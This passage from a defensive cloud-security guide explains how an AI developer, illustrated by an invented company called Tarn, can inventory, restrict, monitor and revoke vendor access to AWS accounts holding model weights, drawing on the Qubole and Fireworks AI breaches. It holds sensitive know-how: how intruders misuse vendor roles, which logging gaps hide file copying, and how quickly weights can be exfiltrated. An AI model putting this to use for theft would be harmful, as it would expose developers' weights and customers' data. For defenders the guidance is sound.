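2. Find out who created the role, from CloudTrail or from the templates in the company's code, and ask them or their old team.
3. Ask the vendors that seem likely, through the contact in the contract, whether the number is theirs.
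4. If nobody has claimed the number by a fixed date, treat the access as unauthorised. The security team should copy the role's policies and look at what it has done before anyone deletes it.

If an unidentified account can access model weights, the developer should block it before finding out whose it is, because a stolen model would do more harm than an angry vendor or a broken dashboard.

### Step 8: Compare the settings with the logins and the purchases

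The inventory so far lists who could get in. The developer also needs a list of who has logged in, and its purchasing department's list of the companies the developer pays. For AWS roles, CloudTrail records logins as successful AssumeRole calls, with the caller's account number. Google Cloud and Entra ID have their own logs.

| In the settings | In the login records | In purchasing | Likely meaning |
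|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A vendor in normal use |
| Yes | No | No | A dormant role, left over from a trial or an ended contract |
| Yes | No | Yes | A product the company pays for but doesn't use, or one that gets its data another way |
| Yes | Yes | No | An unapproved vendor, a former vendor whose software still connects, or an intruder |
| No | No | Yes | A vendor with access by another route, such as a token or an installed agent, or with no access at all |
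| No | Yes | Yes or no | A role that someone has since deleted, or an account that step 1 missed |

Unapproved vendor access often comes from an ordinary product on a free plan that a team set up without telling anyone. The purchasing department can also miss paid products if an employee expensed them or bought them through a reseller.

The developer can find dormant roles by sorting them by last use, a method that AWS and Tenable describe. Tenable suggests investigating any vendor role that has been idle for 90 days. For users' credentials, AWS and Prowler set the limit at 45 days. A role used only for a quarterly report can exceed either limit while the developer still depends on it, so someone should ask the role's owner before deleting it.

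According to AWS's *RoleLastUsed*, an empty result doesn't prove that a role was never used, because AWS reports only the past 400 days. AWS says its more detailed dates for each service can take four hours to appear, include attempts that AWS refused, and don't show individual reads of stored files. These dates can show that a vendor tried to use S3 last week, but not whether it opened a checkpoint.

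A recent last-used date can also mislead. After the Qubole intrusion, a company that sorted its roles by last use would have found Qubole's dormant role near the top, alongside those of its busiest vendors. To notice the problem, it would have had to check where the logins came from or see that purchasing no longer listed Qubole.

Purchasing records are useful even when nobody has logged in. Sentry left a Gainsight app connected, and someone later misused it. A monthly comparison of connected apps with current contracts would have flagged the app at least once before then.

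New access appears between comparisons, so Tenable suggests an automatic alert whenever Access Analyzer reports a new role that trusts an outsider.

### Step 9: Rank the entries

Each entry needs an owner and an expiry date. The owner is an employee who can explain why the vendor has access, and who must renew or remove that access by the expiry date. The end of the contract is a natural expiry date, and a trial might get 30 days. AWS does not enforce a date in a spreadsheet, so somebody has to check it.

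Tarn, the invented AI developer, finishes its inventory on 1 December 2026 with eight entries. It works out each vendor's reach to weights with the permission and encryption checks described earlier, and ranks the entries by four rules, using each rule only to separate entries that are equal under the rules before it:

1. Entries that can read weights directly come first, then those that might find a credential leading to weights, then those with no known route.
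2. Entries without an owner come before those with one.
3. Entries without a current contract come before those with one.
4. Entries with looser trust come first. An access key or a missing external ID is looser than a role that requires an ID, and trusting a vendor's whole account is looser than trusting one of its roles.

| Rank | Vendor | Owner | External ID | Trusted identity | Reach to weights | Last use | Expiry |
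|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Former data platform, training account | None | Required | Vendor's whole account | Direct: `tarn-checkpoints` | 17 October | Contract ended 30 April |
| 2 | Experiment tracker, research account | A researcher | None, uses a bucket policy | Vendor's whole account | Direct: `tarn-runs` | Unknown | None, free plan |
| 3= | Monitoring, research account | Platform team | Required | Vendor's whole account | Direct: `tarn-research`, `tarn-checkpoints`, `tarn-runs`, restored archives | 1 December | 31 March 2027 |
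| 3= | Monitoring, serving account | Platform team | Required | Vendor's whole account | Direct: `tarn-eval`, older releases. New releases through the key for `publisher` | 1 December | 31 March 2027 |
| 5 | Disk scanner, serving account | Security team | Required | One vendor role | Direct: copies on the serving machines' disks | 30 November | 31 August 2027 |
| 6 | Unidentified, research account | None | Missing | Unknown account | Possible: start-up scripts and function settings | None in 400 days | None |
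| 7 | Cost management, serving account | Finance | None, uses an access key | Whoever has the key | None: billing bucket only | 30 November | 30 June 2027 |
| 8 | Data labelling, research account | Data team | Required | One vendor role | None: `tarn-labels` only | 28 November | 31 January 2027 |

The first entry surprises Tarn's engineers, who believed the training account had no vendor roles. Someone created this one before the company decided to keep vendors out, and the employee who managed it left in May. More alarming, the role was last used on 17 October, more than five months after Tarn stopped using the platform. Tarn has to find out who logged in that day as well as remove the role.

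Step 3 revealed the experiment tracker and `tarn-runs`, a bucket of experimental checkpoints that wasn't on Tarn's list of places where it keeps weights. The monitoring vendor's ReadOnlyAccess role in the same account can also read this bucket, so the bucket was added to that vendor's entry. The tracker has no last-use date because it uses an identity in its own account.

The unidentified role ranks sixth of the eight because its policy, SecurityAudit, can't open files in buckets. It would look like the worst by the usual measures, since it trusts an unknown account and requires no external ID. The ranking sets the order in which Tarn narrows or removes access, but Tarn's security team investigates this role the same day because an account that nobody can identify may belong to an intruder.

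The two monitoring roles rank below the former data platform's role, but they will take longer to fix because Tarn's engineers use the monitoring dashboards every day. The old platform's role can be removed without disrupting anyone's work.

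## Narrowing vendor access and what it costs

Tarn can close or narrow most entries in its inventory without the vendors' help. Some measures hold even if an intruder controls everything the vendor owns, while others only make the intruder's work harder. The strongest measure is also the easiest, because it removes access that nobody uses.

### Deleting dormant roles

An intruder can't enter through a role that no longer exists, even with stolen credentials and external IDs. In *SEC03-BP09 Share resources securely with a third party* (2023), AWS tells customers to remove a vendor's role once the vendor no longer needs access. Doing so would probably have protected most of the Qubole victims that Wiz examined.

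Deleting a role is awkward to undo because the customer has to rebuild it with both its policies. A cautious team can first replace the trust policy with one that denies everyone, which blocks new sessions and takes a minute to reverse. If nothing has failed after three months, long enough for a quarterly job to run, the team deletes the role. A role that an intruder may already be using, like the one Tarn's former data platform left behind, needs faster action, including ending any open sessions.

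If a template created the role, the team has to remove it from the template too, or the next run may recreate it. Deleting the role doesn't remove the vendor's other access, such as through access keys or bucket policies.

### Keeping weights in an account without vendors

Tarn meant to keep vendors out of its training account, but its former data platform still had a role there. A bucket policy also let the whole research account, including the monitoring vendor's role, read the checkpoints.

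When the separation works, a vendor with a role in one of the company's other accounts can't read the stored weights, even if that role is broad or AWS later adds permissions to ReadOnlyAccess. An intruder would need the credentials of an identity that the weights account trusts.

Besides moving the buckets, Tarn has to make their policies name individual roles in other accounts, not whole accounts. It should also block AssumeRole calls from outside the organisation by attaching a resource control policy (RCP) to the weights account, so that any vendor role an engineer later creates there won't work.

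If model weights are kept in a separate AWS account that the monitoring vendor can't read, the vendor loses its view of everything in that account, so engineers have to send measurements out themselves or use AWS's own dashboards. Researchers need a new role or an entry in a bucket policy to reach the weights, and a team in a hurry may copy them somewhere easier to reach. The separation also ends when a model goes into use, because the serving machines need a copy of the weights.

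### Explicit denies

If a vendor must work in the same account as the weights, an explicit deny can keep it out of the bucket. This invented policy for `tarn-research` stops everyone except two roles from reading files. The notes are again only for the reader.

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Principal": "*",             // everyone
    "Action": "s3:GetObject*",    // reading files, old versions too
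    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::tarn-research/*",
    "Condition": {
      "ArnNotEquals": {           // except these two roles
        "aws:PrincipalArn": [
          "arn:aws:iam::222222222222:role/researchers",
          "arn:aws:iam::222222222222:role/weights-backup"
        ]
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

A deny rule with a list of exceptions blocks any vendor that someone connects later, which a rule naming only the monitoring vendor would not do. But AWS also refuses any program Tarn forgot to list. Evaluation scripts and copying jobs often run under their own roles, and each one fails until someone adds its role to the list.

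Anyone who can edit the bucket policy can remove the deny rule. Datadog warns that rules on individual buckets also leave gaps as an account grows. A service control policy (SCP) solves both problems, and administrators of the individual accounts can't change it. Tarn could put all its vendor roles under one path, such as `/vendor/`, and use an SCP to block every role on that path from reading files in weight buckets. AWS doesn't let customers change the path of an existing role, so Tarn would have to recreate its current vendor roles and reconnect each product.

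Disks need a separate deny rule. Tarn's disk scanner can copy the weights on the serving machines because the weights are on the same disk as the operating system. If Tarn moved them to a second disk with a tag such as `weights`, it could deny the scanner permission to take snapshots of any disk with that tag. The scanner could still check the main disk for outdated software. Tarn would also have to make sure the scanner's role can't remove the tag.

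### Customer-managed keys

A customer-managed encryption key blocks only identities that lack permission to use it. Most companies let the identity that reads the data use the key too, according to *Sisense Learning Lessons Before the Body Hits the Ground*, a commentary by the security research firm Securosis on a breach at the analytics company Sisense. Even a separate key is weaker than a deny rule, because vendors sometimes get key permissions for unrelated reasons.

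Tarn should therefore create one key for weights and use it for nothing else. If the same key also protected logs or ordinary disks, Tarn would have to let the monitoring vendor or the disk scanner use it. Tarn can also remove the standard statement in the key's policy that lets administrators grant use of the key through permissions policies. A vendor role with `kms:Decrypt` on every key could then decrypt the weights only if the key's own policy named that role.

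Under this strict setup, if the key's policy names only one administrator role and someone deletes that role, Tarn has to ask AWS support to recover control of the key. Every program that loads weights also needs permission to use the key. If someone deletes the key, nobody can read the weights again, but AWS waits at least seven days before deleting a key, which gives Tarn time to notice.

### Metadata-only permissions

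For monitoring and cost products, Tarn can replace ReadOnlyAccess with a list of the operations each product needs, most of which only describe resources. The vendor then can't open files. If Tarn also leaves out operations that return program settings, such as `ecs:Describe*`, an intruder can't read the key for `publisher` either.

The safest way to switch is to create a second role with the narrow policy, connect the product to it in one account, and check CloudTrail for requests that AWS refused. Some of the refused requests will be for data the product doesn't need, and Tarn adds permissions only for features it uses.

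After a vendor's access is narrowed, graphs for new AWS services stay empty until someone updates the policy. Access can also widen again. Datadog Security Labs describes an engineer who attaches full administrator permissions to a vendor role while trying to repair a broken integration. An explicit deny on the model weights would still apply after that change, unless the vendor used its new permissions to remove it. The deny isn't an option for a data platform or managed-training company that works on the weights, because it has to read them.

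### Limits on who may enter, from where and until when

The remaining measures control when a vendor can start a session but not what the session can read. Tarn can combine them in the condition of one trust policy, which otherwise still trusts the vendor's whole account.

```
"Condition": {                // all four must hold
  "StringEquals": { "sts:ExternalId": "example-7f3c" },
  "ArnEquals": {              // one role at the vendor
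    "aws:PrincipalArn":
      "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:role/customer-access"
  },
  "IpAddress": {              // the vendor's addresses
    "aws:SourceIp": "203.0.113.0/24"
  },
  "DateLessThan": {           // until the contract ends
    "aws:CurrentTime": "2027-03-31T00:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

Limiting access to one vendor identity shuts out every other user and role in the vendor's account. FireMon reports that DisruptOps limits its customers' trust policies to the specific roles it uses, so at least one vendor has made this work. If the policy matches the role's name in a condition, the connection keeps working when the vendor deletes and recreates the role, because it doesn't depend on the role's hidden identifier. But anyone at the vendor who can create a role with that name can also get in, and renaming the role still breaks the connection.

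**Source networks.** The address condition would have refused the requests that Sentra saw in the Qubole intrusion, but vendors that run in the cloud often have no fixed addresses. Datadog Security Labs suggests that vendors publish a list of their addresses for customers to import, mainly so that customers can raise an alarm when a request comes from elsewhere. A customer that uses the list to block requests has to update its trust policies whenever the list changes, or the product stops working. The condition also fails if the vendor calls AWS over a private connection, because AWS doesn't record a public IP address for the request.

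AWS checks the trust policy only when a session starts, so a thief who copied temporary credentials from the vendor's servers could use them from another network until they expired. Preventing this requires a second rule that applies to later requests. Slides from AWS (2022) show a bucket policy that refuses all S3 operations unless they come from an expected address range or the customer's own private network, with exceptions for AWS's services, which would otherwise lose access too. Such a rule would protect `tarn-checkpoints` well if only training machines read it. It would break a labelling product, because each labeller's browser requests files from the labeller's own location.

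**Time limits.** An expiry date in the trust policy, unlike one in a spreadsheet, ends the vendor's access through the role even if everyone has forgotten about it. If Qubole's former customers had set one for the end of their contracts, AWS would have refused the intruder. If a customer still uses the vendor and nobody renews the date, its product stops working, perhaps during an incident.

AWS's temporary delegation limits a vendor's access to hours, but it covers only work such as setup, upgrades and occasional maintenance. AWS offers it only to companies that belong to one of its partner programmes and have products in its marketplace. An approver can grant only permissions they hold, and the account's root user can approve at most four hours of access.

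If the vendor uses those hours to create a lasting role, Tarn can't have its weight buckets listed in the role's permission boundary, because the boundary is the same for all the vendor's customers, according to AWS's *Understanding permissions*. Time limits are the weakest measure for a vendor in daily use, because an intruder who gets in before the expiry date has the same access as the vendor.

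### How a data perimeter can let a vendor through

A data perimeter is a set of organisation-wide rules that allow access only from expected identities, resources and networks. Its best-known rule admits only identities that belong to the company. An example resource control policy (RCP) from AWS refuses any S3 request unless the caller's organisation ID matches the customer's or the caller is an AWS service. That rule doesn't affect a vendor that uses a role, though a company might reasonably expect it to keep vendors away from its files.

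1. The vendor's software calls AssumeRole on Tarn's role. At this point the caller is an identity in the vendor's account, with the vendor's organisation ID.
2. AWS returns credentials for a session of Tarn's role. From then on the caller is Tarn's own role, with Tarn's organisation ID.
3. The session requests a checkpoint. AWS compares the organisation IDs, finds that they match, and applies no deny.

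The rule does stop outsiders who use their own identities, such as a vendor that reads a bucket through its resource policy. It has little effect within the company, and FireMon warns that restricting access to one's own organisation still allows attacks from a less secure account on a more secure one.

To stop a vendor role, Tarn needs a rule that either applies while the caller still has the vendor's identity or checks something other than identity.

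| Rule | When the vendor calls AssumeRole | When the session reads a file |
|---|---|---|
| Trust policy of the role | Can refuse by identity, external ID, address or date | No effect |
| SCP | No effect, because the caller belongs to the vendor | Limits the session like any of Tarn's identities |
| RCP on S3 that checks the organisation | No effect | Lets the session through |
| RCP on AssumeRole that checks the organisation | Refuses outsiders that aren't on a list of exceptions | No effect |
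| Bucket policy or RCP that checks the network | No effect, if it covers only S3 | Refuses sessions from unexpected networks |

The RCPs that AWS publishes with its example cover only S3, but an RCP can also apply to the service that handles AssumeRole. Here is the same pattern applied to that service.

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Principal": "*",
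    "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {                // refuse a caller that is
      "StringNotEqualsIfExists": {
        "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-exampletarn",   // not Tarn's,
        "aws:PrincipalAccount": ["111111111111"] // not approved,
      },
      "BoolIfExists": {           // and not an AWS service
        "aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "false"
      }
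    }
  }]
}
```

The list of approved accounts gives Tarn one place to control vendor access. If an engineer creates a role for a vendor that isn't on the list, AWS refuses the vendor's calls even if the role's trust policy allows them. When a contract ends, Tarn can shut the vendor out of every account the policy covers by removing one account number. The rule wouldn't have stopped the Qubole intruder at a company that still had Qubole on its list.

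The rule takes work to introduce because Tarn first needs a complete list of vendor accounts, and any account missing from the list will lose access. The rule doesn't cover services that enter with a signed token, such as Microsoft Defender for Cloud, because they use a different operation.

SCPs and RCPs have no effect in an organisation's management account, the one that sets the rules for the others. Cost vendors often ask for a role there because AWS collects the whole company's bill in that account. Tarn could have AWS deliver the bill to a bucket in another account instead.

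### How many organisations use perimeters

In its November 2026 study, Datadog found that 55% of organisations had some form of data perimeter on AWS. Most had set it up one bucket at a time.

| Where the organisation sets the rule | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 40% | 55% |
| Bucket policies | 33% | 47% |
| Policies on private network connections (VPC endpoints) | 13% | 19% |
| SCPs, which limit the organisation's identities | 0.7% | 2.3% |
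| RCPs, which limit access to its resources | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The 55% figure is weak evidence about vendor roles. Policies on private connections control only the traffic that passes through those connections, and a vendor calling from its own network doesn't use them. Some of the conditions Datadog accepted limit only what AWS's own services may do. An organisation can therefore count as having a perimeter even if every vendor role it has created can still reach all its buckets.

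The last row is the most relevant, because an RCP is the way to control outside AssumeRole calls across a whole organisation. At most about 0.4% of the organisations do this, and probably fewer, since some of their RCPs may cover only S3. Some other organisations may have put address conditions in each role's trust policy, but Datadog didn't examine those conditions.

RCPs are only two years old, which partly explains the low number. But SCPs are much older, and 96% of organisations already use AWS Organizations, which provides both. A more likely reason is that an organisation-wide deny can break many programs at once, while a mistake in a bucket policy breaks only the programs that use that bucket.

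AWS itself describes perimeters as coarse controls that don't replace fine-grained permissions.

### Designs without a standing role

Some products, such as monitoring tools, can work without a role in the customer's account. An agent on each machine can send measurements to the vendor, and AWS can stream measurements from its own services to an outside address. A breach of the vendor then exposes only the data the customer has sent.

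The agent poses a different risk because it is the vendor's software running on the customer's machines, often with administrator rights. A malicious update could read the weights from a serving machine's disk, and no AWS permission check would stop it. Datadog found that 60% of organisations run at least one software component released less than 24 hours earlier. It recommends waiting before installing new versions, because others usually discover malicious ones within a few hours. Tarn could apply the same delay to agents, and limit where the machines may send data and how much they may send.

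A scanner can also run entirely inside the customer's account. The vendor supplies the program, and the customer runs it on a temporary machine under a role reserved for that machine. Only the findings leave the account. The customer has to pay for the machines, install updates and fix faults that the vendor would otherwise handle. If the machine can reach the internet freely, malicious code in the scanner could still send out whatever it reads.

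A vendor may still need access to a product that "runs in your account." AWS's *Understanding permissions* describes a vendor that uses temporary permissions to set up a data-processing system in the customer's account, then needs continuing access to operate it. Tarn should therefore ask who starts and updates the scanner, and which identity they use.

Even the findings are worth protecting, since they list weaknesses that Tarn hasn't fixed yet.

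### Whether a scanner needs to see everything

Security vendors have a good argument for broad access, because a scanner can only warn about faults in resources it can read. Companies lose track of buckets and machines, and those are the ones most likely to have faults. If Tarn grants access only to a list of resources, the scanner misses anything that nobody remembered to add.

The Qubole case gives some support for this, since Sentra was able to warn before the attack that a dormant Qubole role could reach sensitive data. A product that couldn't identify sensitive data could have reported only that the role was unused. Sentra sells this kind of scanning, and it doesn't say what the customer did with the warning.

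However, a scanner can find much of what it looks for, such as a public bucket or an overly broad role, by reading settings without opening any files. Security Magazine's *82% of companies give third parties access to all cloud data* quotes Wiz's researchers as saying that in most cases the vendor doesn't need the permissions it holds. Wiz also sells a scanner, so it had little reason to argue against broad access in general.

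Some checks do need file contents, such as searches for passwords or customers' personal data. Weight files hold billions of numbers, so searching them for card numbers is pointless. Weight files for models from outside are still worth scanning, because some common formats can carry code that runs when a program loads the file. Tarn can have these files scanned in a separate bucket before moving them to the others.

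A developer can let a vendor's scanner read the settings of every resource but not the contents of the buckets that hold model weights. The developer would then get no warnings about other files that people put in those buckets by mistake, such as customer records. That loss seems small, and the developer can search the buckets with its own program.

### What vendors can do

Vendors control the measures that protect all their customers at once. The guide from Datadog Security Labs advises them to request only the permissions a product needs and to document exactly what those are. A setup page can build the policy from the features the customer turns on, so a customer that wants monitoring but not automatic repairs never grants the permissions for repairs.

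The guide also tells vendors to refuse roles that are far too powerful. After connecting, the vendor lists the policies attached to the role, and the guide's sample program rejects the role if they include AdministratorAccess or ReadOnlyAccess. Roles created by following the setup instructions of vendors that recommend ReadOnlyAccess would fail this check. The program checks only policy names, so an equally broad hand-written policy would pass.

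Other measures protect the identity that opens customers' accounts:

- The vendor keeps that identity in an AWS account used for nothing else, so that a break-in at its website doesn't lead straight to it.
- It uses a different role for each part of the world, and customers trust only the one for their region. An intruder in the European system then can't enter American customers' accounts.
- It watches for calls from outside AWS, an unusual number of calls and unfamiliar session names.

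The Qubole intruder connected from a VPN and a rented server and assumed roles at several companies in quick succession, so the first two warning signs were present. Morrow and colleagues could see both from the customers' side. It isn't known whether Qubole had alarms for such signs.

Developers can't check most of this themselves. They can see which identity and addresses a vendor asks them to trust and what permissions it requests. They have to ask about the rest before signing the contract, when the vendor has the most reason to answer.

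## Detecting misuse and cutting a vendor off

Each time a vendor opens a session in a customer's AWS account, that account's activity log, CloudTrail, records it, so the customer can watch for misuse without relying on the vendor's alarms.

### What the logs show

This is an invented, shortened record of a vendor taking on a role. The notes are for the reader only.

```
{
  "eventTime": "2026-12-03T02:14:09Z",      // time, in UTC
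  "eventName": "AssumeRole",
  "sourceIPAddress": "198.51.100.20",       // source address
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AWSAccount",
    "accountId": "111111111111",            // calling account
    "principalId": "AROAEXAMPLE:collector"  // calling identity
  },
  "requestParameters": {
    "roleArn": "arn:aws:iam::222222222222:role/monitoring",
    "roleSessionName": "daily-metrics",     // session name
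    "externalId": "example-7f3c"
  },
  "responseElements": {
    "credentials": {
      "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLE"          // temporary key's ID
    }
  }
}
```

After a vendor logs in, CloudTrail lists its requests under the customer's own role. A search for the vendor's account number therefore finds the logins but nothing the vendor did afterwards. To follow one session, the customer can search for the ID of its temporary key, which appears in both the login record and the session's later requests.

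CloudTrail sorts its records into management events, which cover actions on the account's configuration, and data events, which cover reads and writes of stored data. Taking on a role, listing the account's buckets and reading a password from Secrets Manager are management events. Reading a file and listing the files in a bucket are data events. CloudTrail keeps 90 days of management events for every customer by default, but this history leaves out data events, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. A customer with the default settings would see that an intruder had listed the buckets, but not whether the intruder had then copied any files.

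Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a case like this. An intruder explored a company's buckets, waited almost a month, then returned and caused damage. The company had turned on neither data events nor S3 access logs, so it had no record of whether the intruder had copied files.

AWS's *WKLD.07*, part of its security guidance, advises customers to log data events for every bucket with sensitive or business-critical data. This costs little, at €0.09869 per 100,000 data events in AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, plus storage for the logs. Downloading a one-terabyte model in 8-megabyte pieces takes 125,000 requests, which cost about €0.12 to log. Each time Tarn loaded that model onto a thousand serving machines, logging would cost about €123.

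AWS's *Logging data events* describes filters that limit the cost of logging by recording only selected events. Tarn could log only requests to its weight buckets. It should include requests from its own serving machines, because otherwise a thief's requests made with credentials stolen from those machines would go unrecorded.

CloudTrail delivers log files about five minutes after a request on average, but AWS doesn't guarantee that time. AWS also sells five-minute summaries of data events, which can make a sudden jump in reads easier to spot. S3's access logs cost nothing beyond storage, but they usually take a few hours to arrive and can be incomplete, so they are better for investigating misuse than for triggering alerts.

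If files are encrypted with a customer-managed key, the customer has a partial record of reads even without data events, because CloudTrail logs each decryption by the key service as a management event. To save money, many customers turn on a setting that reuses one key for many files, and the record then identifies only the bucket.

### Signals worth an alarm

No published report mentions whether Qubole's customers had alarms for the signals below, so the last column shows what an alarm would have caught.

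| Signal | Why it works | In the Qubole breach |
|---|---|---|
| First use of a dormant role | Nobody has a reason to log in | Would have fired at the first login, in most of the accounts Wiz examined |
| Source network the vendor doesn't use | Someone who has only the vendor's credentials works from another network | Would have fired at the first login, because the intruder used a VPN and a rented server |
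| New calling identity | A vendor's software normally uses the same identity every time | Would have fired from 14 October, but not for the user that Qubole's own software also used |
| Reads of secrets by a monitoring role | The product needs measurements, not passwords | Doesn't apply directly, but a limit on how many secrets the role could read would have fired within minutes |
| Unusual volume | Bulk copying moves far more data than the product's normal work | Would have fired only with data events on, and only after copying had begun |

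The source network is the most useful of these for a product in daily use. A dormant-role alarm doesn't help a customer whose vendor logs in every hour, and an intruder can switch to the vendor's usual identity, as the Qubole intruder did on 18 October.

Attempts to read secrets are a good sign of misuse, even when they fail, because a monitoring product doesn't need to make them. ReadOnlyAccess doesn't let a monitoring role read values in Secrets Manager, but CloudTrail records the refused request.

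A volume alarm for model weights should count bytes instead of requests. An intruder who downloads whole files can copy a one-terabyte model stored in 5-gigabyte files with only 200 requests. A vendor that collects logs may make more requests than that in a minute. CloudTrail's data events for S3 include the number of bytes sent, which the customer can total for each session.

While Tarn waits to delete a dormant role, it can also use the role to detect login attempts. It does this by leaving the trust policy alone and attaching AWSDenyAll, a managed policy that denies every action. A login still succeeds and Tarn can see it, but the session can't do anything. If Tarn instead changes the trust policy to refuse everyone, later attempts appear only in the caller's logs. The role is safe only while AWSDenyAll stays attached, so deleting the role is still better in the long run.

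All these signals can miss an intruder who works from inside the vendor's systems. In October 2026, someone used credentials from Fireworks AI to take images of Uber drivers' licences from a cloud environment that Uber had set up for the vendor. According to a notice from Uber's lawyers quoted by ITPro, alerting was on but no alert fired, because the intruder used valid credentials and data flows that the break-in at the vendor had opened up. This explanation is plausible, though it benefits Uber by suggesting that its alarms weren't at fault. An intruder on the vendor's own machines can match its usual network, identity and session names, leaving the customer with only the amount of data read and the choice of files as evidence.

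### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with a trillion parameters (weights) takes up about one terabyte if each is stored in one byte. That is 8 trillion bits, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in about 13 minutes.

| Connection speed | 70 billion weights, two bytes each (140 GB) | One trillion weights, one byte each (1 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
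| 10 gigabits per second | 2 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 11 seconds | 80 seconds |

An intruder's actual copying speed depends on their machine and how many files they copy at once. A rented server can have a 10-gigabit connection, and large machines rented inside AWS can be faster.

Suppose an alarm goes off five minutes after the login and an engineer needs another 15 to read it and block the role. At 10 gigabits per second, the larger model is fully copied seven minutes before the engineer finishes. Shorter sessions don't help, because AWS's 15-minute minimum is long enough to copy the whole model. AWS permissions also can't cap how much data a role reads.

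Tarn could respond faster by having a program attach a deny policy to the role as soon as the alarm fires. If that took six minutes from the login, the intruder would have all of the smaller model and about 450 gigabytes of the larger one, which probably wouldn't work without the rest. The program would have to act on something visible at login, such as the source address. If Tarn trusts that signal enough to cut the vendor off without asking anyone, it can usually put the same rule in the trust policy and refuse the login.

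Tarn therefore has to block vendors in advance from accessing weights unless their products require it, and from accessing any credentials that open the weights. If a vendor must read weights, Tarn has to block that vendor's logins and file requests from unexpected networks.

Alarms are enough for data that takes days to copy or that Tarn can make worthless after a theft. Downloads from Qubole's customers ran for days, so an alarm at the first login could have saved much of what they lost. Alarms are also enough for most passwords, if Tarn replaces them before the thief uses them. They suit bills and machine settings too, because these are less sensitive than weights and monitoring and cost vendors' products would break without access to them.

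### Cutting the vendor off, in order

To cut a vendor off, the customer first saves a copy of the existing policies for the investigation, then replaces the trust policy on the vendor's role with one that lets no one assume it. The customer has to do this in every account where the vendor has a role, cancel any access keys the vendor holds, and remove the vendor from bucket and encryption key policies.

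**2. Ending live sessions.** Changing the trust policy doesn't affect sessions that are already open, which can last up to 12 hours. According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, nobody can revoke the credentials, but AWS checks their permissions on every request. The customer can therefore attach a policy to the role that denies all requests from sessions that began before a chosen time.

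```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "DateLessThan": {         // sessions that began earlier
        "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-03T02:40:00Z"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The AWS console can attach such a policy automatically and names it AWSRevokeOlderSessions. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that the policy doesn't apply to someone who assumes the role again later. The customer therefore has to close the trust first, or the intruder's software can call AssumeRole again and get a session that the deny doesn't cover. A customer that no longer needs the product can instead attach AWSDenyAll, which blocks both old and new sessions.

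The customer should also check whether the vendor role assumed any other role in the account, because those sessions have their own credentials and continue after the vendor role is cut off. It should not wait for the vendor to remove the intruder, because sessions can outlast changes on the vendor's side. Similarly, AWS points out that when a company uses a central login service, changes to a person's login there don't end that person's open AWS sessions. AWS's temporary delegation has its own control for ending a vendor's access early.

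On Google Cloud, a vendor that signs in as itself usually loses access within minutes after the customer deletes its grant. If the vendor impersonates one of the customer's service accounts, the customer also has to deal with tokens already issued.

**3. Replace every secret the role could read.** If the customer did this before the first two steps, the intruder could read the new secrets too. The customer should start with the values that CloudTrail shows someone fetched from Secrets Manager and any credential that gives access to model weights. Secrets can also sit in start-up scripts or ordinary files, so the full list should come from what the role could read. Deleting a file doesn't cancel the password or token in it. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) makes this point about keys that users of Notion, a note-taking service, had typed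 into its AI chat. Users have to replace each key at the service that issued it.

The logs can also show which AWS keys the thief has tried. The Qubole intruder tested stolen keys by calling `GetCallerIdentity`, which appears in the log of the account that owns the key. So a call from an unfamiliar address is a strong sign that someone has stolen the key.

**4. Determine what the intruder read.** If data events were on, the customer can list every file the intruder read and its size. Otherwise, it has to assume the intruder took everything the role could open. The search should begin well before the first known login. BleepingComputer's advice on Qubole, in AndreyEx's translation, was to check CloudTrail from 1 October, two weeks before the earliest activity Wiz traced. The intruder's known logins began on 14 October, so former Qubole customers with only the default 90-day history will start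 to lose the records of them in mid-January 2027.

Someone used the former data platform's role at Tarn on 17 October, and Tarn noticed on 1 December. By then, any session from that day had ended. Tarn still has the login record, but it never turned on data events for `tarn-checkpoints`, and S3's default key leaves no decryption records. Its best remaining clue is the AWS bill, because AWS charges a bucket's owner for data sent to the internet. A charge for several terabytes on a day when nobody at Tarn downloaded anything would suggest theft. The absence of a charge would be weaker evidence that nothing was taken, since copying to a machine in the same AWS Region normally costs nothing. Unless Tarn can rule out a copy, it has to treat those checkpoints as stolen.

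### What a vendor's notice can deliver

The Qubole activity began on 14 October. Wiz published its report 26 days later, on 9 November, two weeks after the activity stopped. Some victims probably heard sooner, since Sentra found the intrusion in its own customers' accounts. A former Qubole customer with no security company monitoring its account could have learned of the intrusion only from the press or from a private notice, if Qubole sent one.

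Fireworks AI was much faster. It identified malicious activity on 6 October 2026 and told affected customers between 7 and 9 October. Uber says its data was stolen on 7 October and that Fireworks notified it on 9 October. Notice within three days can still come too late to prevent a theft that takes minutes.

Early notices can also be wrong. UA.News reports that on 2 November Fireworks told Notion about unauthorised access that it believed affected only synthetic test data. The next morning, Notion cut the connection and deleted its files at Fireworks. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruder might have taken real records, and on 8 November the companies knew which ones. Notion was right to act on the first notice, because waiting for a confirmed list would have left the connection open for five more days.

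Other notices leave out the information customers most need. After unauthorised activity between 4 and 20 October on Brev, its service for renting development machines, NVIDIA told customers it had replaced their machines' login keys. According to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*, it didn't explain how the intruder got in or say whether anyone had reached customers' data.

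A contract can require the vendor to report a suspected breach within a day, provide its logs and the intruder's addresses, and disable the affected identity when asked. These duties should cover any misuse of the identity that can assume the customer's role, because a clause about "customer data held by the vendor" might not cover a case like Qubole's, in which the stolen files were in the customers' own accounts. They should also last as long as the role exists, even after the customer stops using the vendor, since many of the companies in Wiz's investigation had stopped using Qubole.

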